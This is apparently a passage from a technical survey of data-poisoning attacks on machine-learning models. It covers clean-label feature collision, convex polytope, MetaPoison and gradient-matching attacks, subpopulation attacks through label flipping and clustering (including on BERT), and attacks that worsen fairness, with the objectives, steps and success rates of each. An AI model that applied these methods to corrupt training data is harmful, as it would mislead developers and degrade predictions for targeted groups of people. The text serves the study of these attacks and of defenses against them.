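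Suciu and colleagues also designed StingRay, a clean-label attack that can run at different levels of attacker knowledge. It picks training examples that already have the desired label and resemble the target, gives them a few of the target's features, and discards any that would visibly harm the classifier. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, the attacker adds ten of the app's features to each of up to 425 harmless apps, about 0.5% of the training set. Antivirus programs assign the labels in this setting, so the added features could cause a harmless app to be labeled malicious. To test this, Suciu and colleagues built such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of 11,847 apps made from harmless ones, 89% still passed as harmless.

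Suciu and colleagues report that StingRay works for a range of weaker attackers. However, their clearest figures on the effect of missing knowledge come from an evasion attack on handwritten digits. It succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 19% of the time in one test where the attacker had only part of the victim's training data. When the attacker could not see the borders of the images, the attack still looked successful on the attacker's own model but mostly failed on the victim's. A poisoner who works with a substitute model runs the same risk. StingRay's image version also needs a lot of access, since poisoned images must fill at least an eighth of every training batch, according to Shafahi and colleagues.

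The convex polytope attack addresses the unknown network directly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, noticed that colliding with the target is more than the attacker needs. Suppose two poisoned ships have the features (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the target, a frog, has (0, 0). Neither ship is near the frog. But any straight line that puts both ships on the ship side also puts every point between them there, including the frog. In general, a linear classifier that gives all poisoned images one label must give the target the same label if the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. The attacker therefore minimizes

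$$\Big\| f(t) - \sum_j c_j\, f(x_j) \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } c_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j c_j = 1$$

over the poisoned images $x_j$ and the weights $c_j$, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of the base image. Not knowing the victim's network, they train several substitutes on similar data and add up this quantity over all of them, with separate weights for each. The looser condition is easier to satisfy in many networks at once. It also leaves fewer traces of the target in the poisoned images. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues extended feature collision to several substitutes, one poisoned photo of a hook contained almost a whole fish.

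Zhu, Huang and colleagues placed five poisoned ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500 and attacked 50 frog images, one at a time, on eight types of network, two of which were not among the substitutes. In transfer learning, feature collision never exceeded 50% success on any network, while their attack came close to 50% or exceeded it on most. Their attack also transferred when the substitutes and the victim shared no training images. In end-to-end fine-tuning, it almost never worked, so they applied the condition at several depths of the network. This raised success above 60% for victims whose type was among the substitutes, but GoogLeNet, which was not, remained very difficult to attack.

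*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) criticized the algorithm as very slow and proposed a successor with about 50% higher success on some victims. Both attacks still start from a feature extractor that exists before the victim trains.

### Looking two steps ahead

To attack a network trained from scratch, Huang and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues had differentiated through 60 to 200 training steps for deep networks. MetaPoison uses two:

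$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1), \qquad x \leftarrow x - \gamma\, \nabla_x L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

$L$ is the ordinary training loss with the poisoned images $x$ included, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the network gives the target the label the attacker wants. The attacker calculates how changing the poisoned images now would affect $L_{\text{adv}}$ two training steps later, then adjusts the images to reduce it, with step size $\gamma$.

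Looking two training steps ahead on a single network is not enough, because the victim will start from different random parameters and train on the data in a different order. Huang and colleagues found that images made on one network at one stage of training overfitted to it and failed on others. They averaged the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarted each network from new random parameters once it had trained long enough. They argue that looking further ahead could hurt, because numerical errors accumulate and the images adapt to one training run.

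In these experiments, the attacker altered 500 (1%) of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, plus a small shift in color. The victim then trained from scratch. For every network design and pair of classes tested, 40% to 90% of the trained networks gave the target the attacker's label. Each rate is based on ten target images, with six networks trained per target. The attack worked better in fine-tuning, where about 25 altered images were enough for 100% success. Unlike in feature collision, the poisoned images did not lie near the target in feature space.

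Huang and colleagues then uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its architecture or training settings. Even without this information, more than 15% of their attacks succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, though this success rate is much lower than on their own networks.

### Matching gradients

Training and differentiating through 24 networks takes a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calculates that MetaPoison uses as much as 8,893 passes of ordinary training. The attack in *Witches' Brew* needs only one pretrained network and does not look ahead to later training steps.

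It starts from the trivial attack that clean labels rule out. If the mislabeled target were in the training set, the victim would compute its gradient and follow it. The attacker can't insert the target, but they can alter other images until their combined gradient points the same way. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_{\text{p}}$ the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker minimizes

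$$B = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{p}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{p}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues compare only directions because gradient lengths vary greatly during training.

A victim who takes a step of size $\eta$ against the training gradient $g$ changes the attacker's loss by approximately

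$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{adv}}$$

If the angle between $g$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is less than 90 degrees, a small training step by the victim lowers the attacker's loss. For example, if $g_{\text{adv}} = (1, 0)$, $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.06, even though most of the step is perpendicular to $g_{\text{adv}}$. With $g = (-0.6, 0.8)$, it rises by the same amount. These estimates hold only for small steps. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ stays above some positive value from a certain point on, the gradient of the attacker's loss goes to zero. The victim's training thus reaches a stationary point of the attacker's loss, which is usually a local minimum, but the loss there may still be high.

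The least certain part of this argument is the assumption about the cosine. The attacker aligns the gradients for the parameters of one finished network, but the victim's network passes through thousands of other parameter values as it trains from a random start. No theorem guarantees that the alignment carries over, so Geiping and colleagues measured it. On clean data, the cosine between the training gradient and the attacker's was positive early in training and then became negative, which means that ordinary training moves the network away from the attacker's goal. With poisoned images in the data, the cosine stayed positive throughout.

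Victims also commonly use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images on each pass. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attack succeeded every time without augmentation but only 32.5% of the time when the victim used it. Geiping and colleagues then applied random crops and flips while computing the poisoned images, and the success rate rose to 91%.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images altered by up to 16 brightness levels and ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and MetaPoison in 42.5%. The feature collision and Bullseye Polytope objectives, run in the same framework, succeeded in 1.25% and 3.75%. Each rate is an average over ten random targets, with eight victim networks per target.

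On ImageNet, the attack made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassify the target 80% of the time, with 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 levels. Computing the altered images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's service, with 0.1% of the images altered by up to 32 levels. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

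The small ImageNet percentages represent a large share of one class. All poisoned images come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. Altering 0.05% of the dataset therefore changes about half of that class, and altering 0.1% changes nearly all of it.

### The same test for every attack

The original papers tested these attacks on different networks, with different limits on the pixels and often with a few hand-picked classes. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced the original conditions and then changed one thing at a time, usually with 100 trials per test. Besides feature collision and the convex polytope attack, they included two backdoor attacks with correct labels. The table shows success rates in percent:

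| Change to the original conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimizer, normalized and augmented data | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pretrained on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
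| Network type unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target photo flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

Two of the unchanged figures mean little, because the convex polytope attack had already used ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor had already attacked an unfamiliar network. Feature collision lost the most overall. Its original test used a small, outdated network and set no hard limit on pixel changes, and some of its "clean" images were no longer recognizable. The convex polytope attack still worked under a tighter pixel limit, but ordinary training methods weakened it. Its success fell to 37% with augmentation and normalization alone, and to 12% when training also used the standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (the paper's main text gives 19%). Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that this optimizer makes networks harder to poison.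 Their figures support this for the convex polytope attack, but feature collision succeeded more often with it than with the older optimizer (51% against 42%).

Even mirroring the target photo defeated most of the attacks. This matters in practice because an attacker who wants a camera to miss their car doesn't know which picture the camera will take.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set one common task for all attacks, with random targets and pixel changes of at most 8 levels. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 25 of 2,500 images, and for training from scratch 500 of 50,000. They ran similar tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 250 altered images. The success rates of the attacks without triggers, again in percent, were:

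| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |

In transfer learning, an attack's success depended most on whether the attacker knew the network. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker didn't, so even the strongest of these attacks relied on knowledge that the convex polytope attack was meant to make unnecessary. Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching on TinyImageNet is uncertain because that test had only 25 trials.

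Gradient matching was the only attack here that often succeeded against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, but its 26% success rate was far below the 90% in its original test. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark and obtained an average of 30% with one surrogate network, a ResNet-18. The rate was 45% on ResNet-18 victims, 36% on a similar network and 8% on an older type called VGG11. Success on the same kind of network was therefore half that of the original test, which had twice the pixel limit, and changing the victim network lowered it by up to 37 more points. Using six surrogates, two of each type, raised the average to 41%. MetaPoison was not part of the benchmark. All the victims were convolutional networks trained by the standard methods of 2020, so the figures don't show how well the attacks would work against newer architectures and training methods.

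Success rates also depend on how many images an attacker could realistically place. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would hold 0.01% of the dataset. The smallest share for which Geiping and colleagues report 80% success is five times as large. An attacker can avoid the limit of a single class by altering images in several, as Huang and colleagues showed with MetaPoison. They made the network give a target bird whatever label they chose in 40–50% of cases, but they had to alter 10% of the training set.

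## How does an attack on a subpopulation work, and how much damage does it do?

Targeted attacks often fail on a mirrored copy of the photo they were computed for, so the attacker has to know the exact input in advance. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker only needs to know what kind of input it will be. Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation attacks in 2020 and presented them at the security conference CCS in 2021. The basic version is much simpler than the clean-label attacks. The attacker takes examples from the chosen subpopulation, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training data.

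### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add training examples but can't change or delete the victim's own, or alter anything at test time. They can't see the training set or the trained parameters, but they have auxiliary data and enough computing power to train a model comparable to the victim's. They also know the loss function and, in all but one of the experiments, the network architecture. Severi and Oprea (2021), two of the paper's authors, call this a gray-box attacker in their lecture notes, *Poisoning attacks*.

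In the experiments, the auxiliary data matches the victim's data as closely as possible, because both come from splitting one dataset. An attacker who collected their own photos would have a looser match. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a good generative model could replace the auxiliary data, but they did not try this.

The attacker must also control the labels, so the attack is better suited to systems in which contributors supply them. Film reviews are an example, since each comes with its author's rating.

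### Defining the group and the damage

A filter function $F$ describes the group. It returns 1 for inputs that belong to it, such as photos of stop signs in snow, and 0 for all others. If $A(D)$ is the model that results from training on the data $D$, and $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples, the two kinds of damage are

$$\text{Target} = \Pr[A(D \cup D_p)(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1] - \Pr[A(D)(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1]$$

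$$\text{Collateral} = \Pr[A(D \cup D_p)(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0] - \Pr[A(D)(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0]$$

where $x$ is a random natural input and $y$ its correct label. If the clean model misclassifies 10% of snowy stop signs and the poisoned model 60%, the target damage is 50 percentage points. It can never exceed the clean model's accuracy on the group, so an attacker gains little from a group that the model already gets wrong. Jagielski and colleagues estimate both quantities on test data that neither the attacker nor the victim has used.

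The same definition covers two older attacks as extreme cases. The attack is a targeted attack when $F$ returns 1 for a single photo, and it becomes an availability attack as $F$ expands to include all snowy stop signs, then all stop signs, and finally every sign. Any wrong label counts as an error here, although an attacker could also aim for a specific wrong label.

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as inputs that lie close together according to some measure of distance. The measure can be the distance between two images' features in a network, or a rule that sets the distance to 0 for two people of the same race and age group and 1 for any other pair, as in much research on fairness.

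### Choosing a group by annotation or by clustering

An attacker who already knows which subpopulation they want to harm can use FeatureMatch, which selects all examples with a given combination of annotations. For a model that predicts gender from face photos, the annotations might be race and age. They can come from the dataset, or the attacker can add them by hand.

Others had carried out attacks of this kind before. Jagielski and colleagues mention one on CIFAR-10 that targeted green cars, but its designers measured success only on the car photos they had chosen. Such a test can't show whether the model fails on green cars in general or has memorized wrong labels for a few photos.

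ClusterMatch requires no annotations. The attacker:

1. Trains a network of their own on the auxiliary data.
2. Runs the auxiliary examples through it and records their features at one of the layers.
3. Compresses these features to ten numbers per example with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Divides the examples into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each example to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its examples.
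5. Picks one cluster as the target. An input belongs to the group if its compressed features are closer to this cluster's center than to any other.

The choice of layer for clustering makes a large difference. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, target damage over the five worst-hit groups averaged 18.7 points when clustering raw pixels and 32.7 when clustering the last layer's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues say the damage rises with every layer. That holds for the ten worst-hit groups, but for the five worst-hit, the second-to-last layer gave slightly less damage than the one before it. The number of clusters mattered little between 50 and 400. With too few, the attack may visibly lower overall accuracy, and with 400, some groups had no members in the test set.

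The clusters only roughly match categories a person would name. In face photos, one cluster contained mostly older white men, and another mostly bearded men and men with darker skin. An attacker can look through the clusters for one that suits their purpose. For example, someone who wants to disrupt a self-driving car could use them to find the street signs that are easiest to attack.

### Why mislabeled examples harm the group and little else

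After choosing a group, the attacker draws examples of it from the auxiliary data and gives them all the same wrong label, the one with the highest loss. The poisoning rate $\alpha$ is the ratio of these added examples to the group's examples already in the training set. If the victim's training set has 100 photos of snowy stop signs, a rate of 1 adds 100 mislabeled ones and a rate of 2 adds 200. This method, called label flipping, works for images, text and tables because the attacker doesn't have to alter the inputs.

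A simple calculation shows why the rate is relative to the group and not to the whole training set. Suppose a model gives every member of the group the same probability $q$ of having the correct label. With $n$ correctly labeled members and $\alpha n$ mislabeled ones, the cross-entropy loss on the group is

$$-n \log q - \alpha n \log(1 - q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 1/(1 + \alpha)$. At rates of 0.5, 1 and 2, the model learns probabilities of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. It therefore switches to the wrong label for the whole group as soon as mislabeled examples outnumber correct ones, regardless of how much other data the victim has. Real networks change more gradually, because they don't treat every member alike and also learn from similar examples outside the group. In the experiments, some groups lost accuracy at a rate of 0.5, and no group fell to zero accuracy even at a rate of 2.

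The same reasoning explains the low collateral damage. Severi and Oprea use a picture in which a straight boundary separates a green cluster of points from a blue and an orange cluster, which share one label. The attacker adds points from the orange cluster with the green label, and training moves the boundary until most of the orange points are on the green side. If the orange and blue clusters are far apart, the boundary can pass between them and the blue points keep their label. If they overlap, any boundary that reassigns the orange points also reassigns some blue ones. Low collateral damage thus depends on choosing a group that the model can separate from the rest of the data, such as a cluster in a network's last layer.

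### Adjusting the pixels as well

For images, the attacker can start from the mislabeled photos and adjust their pixels to make them more harmful. The influence attack does this with Koh and Liang's formula, extended from one test photo to a whole group. It does not hide the changes, so a pixel can take any value an image file allows.

Jagielski and colleagues also propose a cheaper version called gradient optimization. It treats the poisoned model as the clean model plus one more training step. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on group members with their correct labels, and let $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the contributions of the clean and poisoned examples to the training gradient. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the group by approximately

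$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot (g_c + g_p)$$

The attacker can influence only $g_p$, so they adjust the pixels to make $g_a \cdot g_p$ as negative as possible. Training on the poisoned photos then moves the parameters in a direction that raises the group's loss. The published formula maximizes this product instead, which has much the same effect if the group's examples carry the wrong label. Both versions are equivalent to the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, so the attacker avoids the most computationally intensive step.

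### Damage by dataset and model

The experiments used four datasets. CIFAR-10 provided 25,000 training images, 25,000 auxiliary images and 10,000 test images. UTKFace contains photos of faces, and a model trained on 7,000 of them predicted each person's gender. For IMDB, a model trained on 12,500 film reviews classified reviews as positive or negative. UCI Adult contains demographic records, which a small network with ten hidden neurons used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

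For each of the first three datasets, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a small and a large model. The large models were VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT, a pretrained language model, with all layers fine-tuned (134 million parameters for VGG-16 and 110 million for BERT). The small models were the same networks with only the end retrained, except for CIFAR-10, where the small model was a convolutional network trained from scratch. The table shows the results of label flipping with ClusterMatch. Damage is in percentage points, averaged over the five groups with the highest target damage.

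| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Target damage, rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Average group size | Collateral damage, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 121 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 181 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 48 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 38 | 2.9 |
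| IMDB, BERT, last layers | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 171 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 136 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 45 | 1.4 |

The attack did the most damage to the fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 1, error rose by an average of 61.6 points on the five worst-hit groups and by 73.8 points on the worst-hit one. These groups had about 180 members each, so the attacker added roughly 0.7% to the training set. On film reviews, the BERT model with only its last layers retrained lost little accuracy until mislabeled reviews outnumbered the correctly labeled ones in the group. The fully fine-tuned BERT already lost 20.4 points of accuracy on its worst-hit group at a rate of 1.

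Groups chosen by annotation were usually harder to attack than groups found by clustering. On the UTKFace model with only its last layer retrained, damage to the five worst-hit groups at a rate of 2 averaged 19.2 points with FeatureMatch and 33.5 with ClusterMatch. On UCI Adult, the averages were 19.5 and 36.7. More poison didn't always do more damage. The highest damage to any annotated UCI Adult group was 46.7 points at a rate of 1 but 25 at a rate of 2. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to how unpredictable training is with non-convex losses.

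The collateral damage is small in percentage points but applies to many more inputs. In the CIFAR-10 test set, a group of this size has about 70 members, so target damage of 61.6 points means about 45 additional errors. Collateral damage of 1.3 points on the remaining 9,930 images means about 130 more. By this rough count, most of the new errors were outside the attacked group. The fine-tuned UTKFace model would make about 13 additional errors inside the group and 175 outside, and its overall error rate would rise from 3.7% to nearly 7%. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice that increase. Some of these errors may be due to chance differences between training runs, as the slightly negative figure for one of the IMDB models suggests.

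These results assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can build a similar network to find the clusters. Jagielski and colleagues removed this assumption by attacking the fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with clusters from a different network, ResNet-50. At a poisoning rate of 1, average target damage over the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 points to about 16. Collateral damage was at most 2 points. They conclude that knowing the architecture helps but isn't necessary, though the size of the drop shows that it helps a great deal. Target damage was also about 16 points at the other two poisoning rates, which they don't explain. If the mislabeled examples alone had caused the damage, one would expect four times as many of them to do more.

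### Large models and optimized images

Fine-tuning all layers made both pretrained networks more accurate but also easier to attack by label flipping. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries that are more specific to each subpopulation. That would make sense, because a model that trains only its last layer has to separate fixed features with straight boundaries, so it can't easily reassign a small cluster among them. A network that trains all its layers can move the cluster's features away from their neighbors.

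The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though. Each model had its own clusters, so the attacks on small and large models targeted different groups. The large models also started with higher accuracy, so their accuracy could fall further. When a student asked about model size, Severi and Oprea answered that it was hard to draw conclusions because several factors matter, such as the variance of the training data. Gupta and colleagues later tested the effect of size on fixed, annotated groups.

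Adjusting the pixels had the opposite pattern and worked only on the smaller model. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on ten UTKFace groups, with these average target damages in percentage points:

| Model | Attack | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last layer | Label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| VGG-16, last layer | Gradient optimization | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| VGG-16, last layer | Influence | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
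| VGG-16, all layers | Label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| VGG-16, all layers | Gradient optimization | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

On the model with only its last layer trained, the influence attack at a rate of 0.5 did about twice as much damage as label flipping at a rate of 2, which used four times as many photos. It took 5.4 hours to compute a set of poisoned photos, while gradient optimization took 40 seconds. The influence attack ran 250 steps rather than 50, and each step took about 100 times as long. On the fine-tuned network, it would have taken more than a day per group, so Jagielski and colleagues abandoned it. Gradient optimization still took less than a minute there, but at rates of 1 and 2 its photos did less damage than ordinary mislabeled ones.

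Jagielski and colleagues point to the finding that influence functions are unreliable for deep networks. Gradient optimization approximates the influence formula, so it would have the same problem. A likely reason is that the attacker computes the pixel changes for the parameters of one clean model. The altered photo's features stay the same throughout training if only the last layer trains, but they change if all layers train, and the alterations may then no longer push training in the intended direction. A mislabeled but unaltered photo doesn't depend on this calculation, because it resembles the other members of its group whatever the parameters are.

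### How far to trust the figures

Jagielski and colleagues attacked many groups, measured the damage to each on the test set and reported averages for the worst one, five and ten. An attacker, however, has to choose a group before the victim trains. They could first attack a model of their own and pick the group that is hit hardest, but the experiments don't show how well this would predict the worst-hit groups in the victim's model. The averages also don't show the damage to a typical group. For IMDB, Jagielski and colleagues tested only a sample of clusters because the experiments took so long.

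Picking the worst results from a long list also favors groups that did badly by chance, and chance plays a larger role in groups with fewer test members. Jagielski and colleagues don't report how many test members each group has, but the results give some indication. For the UTKFace model with a retrained last layer, the highest damage was 0.222 at rates of 0.5 and 1, and 0.556 at a rate of 2. These are 2/9 and 5/9 to three decimals, which suggests groups with nine test photos or a small multiple of nine. Scaling from the training data gives about 35 per group, so 36 is also possible. A single photo would then shift the result by 3 to 11 percentage points. A useful control would be to retrain the models without poison and again pick the five groups whose error rose most, but the published results don't include one.

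The CIFAR-10 results are less open to this objection. At a rate of 1, the error of the fine-tuned VGG-16 rose by an average of 51.8 points across the ten worst-hit groups. Together, these groups had about 700 test images, too many for chance to explain a rise that large.

The counts of poisoned examples are also not entirely clear. The paper's introduction reports an error of 74% on a CIFAR-10 group with only 126 poisoned examples, while the table for this result lists a group size of 144. The two figures may be compatible, because the table averages the sizes of the worst-hit groups at three poisoning rates, and the worst-hit group can differ between rates. On UCI Adult, according to the text, 48 poisoned examples cause a damage of 66.7 points at a rate of 2. But the table lists 48 as the group size, so a rate of 2 would mean about 97 poisoned examples, which is about twice the stated number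 but still small.

The choice of attack, however, tends to make the measured damage smaller. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, point out that most of these experiments used random label flipping, a relatively weak attack, on a few selected groups. Using stronger attacks and many more groups, they confirmed that some groups are much easier to attack than others. The published figures therefore probably overstate the damage to a typical group, but an attacker might do more damage than they show to the most vulnerable groups.

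### Attacks on fairness

A subpopulation attack on a group of people is also an attack on fairness. A short earlier paper on the attack by Jagielski and colleagues named fairness and finance as areas of concern. In the UCI Adult experiments, an attack at a rate of 2 reduced the income model's accuracy on Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, the easiest annotated group to attack was people aged 60 or over in a category that included Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy on this group fell from 100% to 60%, while accuracy on white people between 30 and 45 fell by 15.2 points. The 60% figure could come from only five test photos, so its exact value means little. Still, the attack worked on groups defined by race and age even though the model's only input was pixels. Jagielski and colleagues infer that the network had learned to represent these attributes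 while being trained to predict gender.

Two other groups attacked fairness directly in the same year. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to worsen disparate impact, which is the share of a disadvantaged group that receives a favorable prediction divided by the corresponding share of an advantaged group. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. Their attacker takes a validation set, labels every disadvantaged person in it as favorable and every advantaged person as unfavorable, and adjusts a poisoned example to maximize the model's loss on these labels. This pushes the model toward unfavorable predictions for the disadvantaged group and favorable ones for the advantaged group.

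They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida, where the task was to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The attack widened the gap between the groups with only a modest loss of accuracy, whereas an ordinary availability attack affected fairness much less. It also worked when the attacker had to use a surrogate model, but its effect became erratic and accuracy fell noticeably once poisoned examples exceeded about 20%. Poisoned examples computed against logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines and less well to decision trees.

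Developers can try to prevent unequal treatment by training a model under a fairness constraint, but Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that this can make poisoning easier. They studied equalized odds, which requires a model to have similar error rates for two groups among people with the same true label. The fairness gap is the largest difference between the two groups' error rates. In their more limited attack, the attacker can only choose which genuine, correctly labeled examples to add to the training data.

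On COMPAS, the attacker added examples equal to 10% of the clean data. The fairness gap on test data rose from 0.21 to 0.26 for an unconstrained model, from 0.06 to 0.37 for a model constrained to a gap of at most 0.01 on its training data, and from 0.07 to 0.53 for a model that had to meet the fairness rule exactly on its training data. The constrained models thus ended up less fair than the unconstrained one. They also became less accurate, and at 20% poison they did little better than a model that gives everybody the same prediction.

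The attack works because the constraint gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Most of the added examples belonged to the smallest combination of race and outcome, which had few clean examples to outweigh them. An unconstrained model misclassified the added examples and learned from the rest. A constrained model had to equalize the error rates, and it did so partly by making more errors on the majority. The experiment favored the attacker, because Chang and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the clean training data and removed the hardest examples from both the training and test data. They removed these examples because accuracy on the full dataset was too low to show the effects of poisoning.

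*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) proposes a gradient-based influence attack, which is slow but lets the attacker trade damage to fairness against damage to accuracy. It also proposes an "anchoring" attack, which is subtler but doesn't offer this control. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) prove that a simple poisoning strategy can make naive Bayes classifiers, which treat all features as independent, maximally unfair. They report that their attack also works on a wide range of other models.

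### Using clusters to choose targets

Clusters can also help an attacker who fixes the targets in advance, as long as any members of the cluster will do. Jagielski and colleagues ran two existing targeted attacks unchanged and compared using 30 photos from one cluster as targets with using 30 photos picked at random.

Jagielski and colleagues ran Koh and Liang's attack on photos of dogs, using a single poisoned training image. They tried ten sets of 30 clustered photos and ten sets of 30 random ones. In the best set of each kind, all 30 photos were misclassified. Over the best five sets of each kind, the attack succeeded on 60% of the clustered photos and 24% of the random ones. Successful attacks took 250 optimization steps, or about 30 minutes, on clustered photos and 380 steps, or 45 minutes, on random ones. Koh and Liang's original attack, on 30 photos of one dog, had taken 2,000 steps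 and four hours. Jagielski and colleagues attribute most of the time saved to the new dog photos, which were easier to attack, rather than to clustering, since attacks on random photos were also much faster than the original.

The second test used the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* on CIFAR-10, with 500 altered training images and 24 attacks each on random and clustered targets. On average, the attack succeeded on 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones. This is a relative improvement of 86%, but only from about two images out of 30 to four. Much of the gain comes from one cluster, in which 95.1% of the targets were misclassified. Without the most successful attack in each group, the averages would be about 6.2% and 9.8%.

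## What decides how many poisoned examples an attack needs?

Jagielski and colleagues found that the same poisoning rate does far more damage to some groups than to others, so an attacker can't work out how many examples they need from the rate alone. The number also depends on which faulty model the attacker aims for and on the size of the victim's model. For backdoors in language models, it seems to depend very little on the size of the training set.

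Papers are hard to compare on this question because they report the number of poisoned examples relative to different totals. For example, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues on the fine-tuned VGG-16 used one poisoned example for each clean example in the attacked group, but that number was only 0.7% relative to the whole training set.

### The position of the attacked group

Rose and colleagues measured how difficult a group is to attack as the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes a model misclassify half of the group, divided by the size of the whole clean training set. They chose half because a few outliers had often decided the result in earlier tests that required the model to misclassify every member. They attacked a linear support vector machine, mainly with a model-targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a faulty model and then looks for examples that lead training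 to it.

Rose and colleagues began with 1,430 synthetic datasets of points in a plane, each with two classes. The datasets differed in the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. K-means divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and the attacker tried to make the model misclassify one group, meaning the points of one class within one cluster. Rose and colleagues excluded any group in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the points, leaving 12,317 groups.

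When the classes overlapped, most groups were easy to attack because a small shift in the decision boundary misclassified many of their points. In one such dataset, the hardest group to attack required 70 poisoned points, or 3.5% of the training set. In a dataset with well-separated classes, groups were harder to attack on average and differed more from one another, with the required share ranging from just over 5% to just under 36%.

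The difficulty of attacking a group correlated strongly with a difference in loss on the clean training data. This difference is the lowest loss of any model that misclassifies at least half of the group, minus the clean model's loss. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group did not correlate strongly with difficulty.

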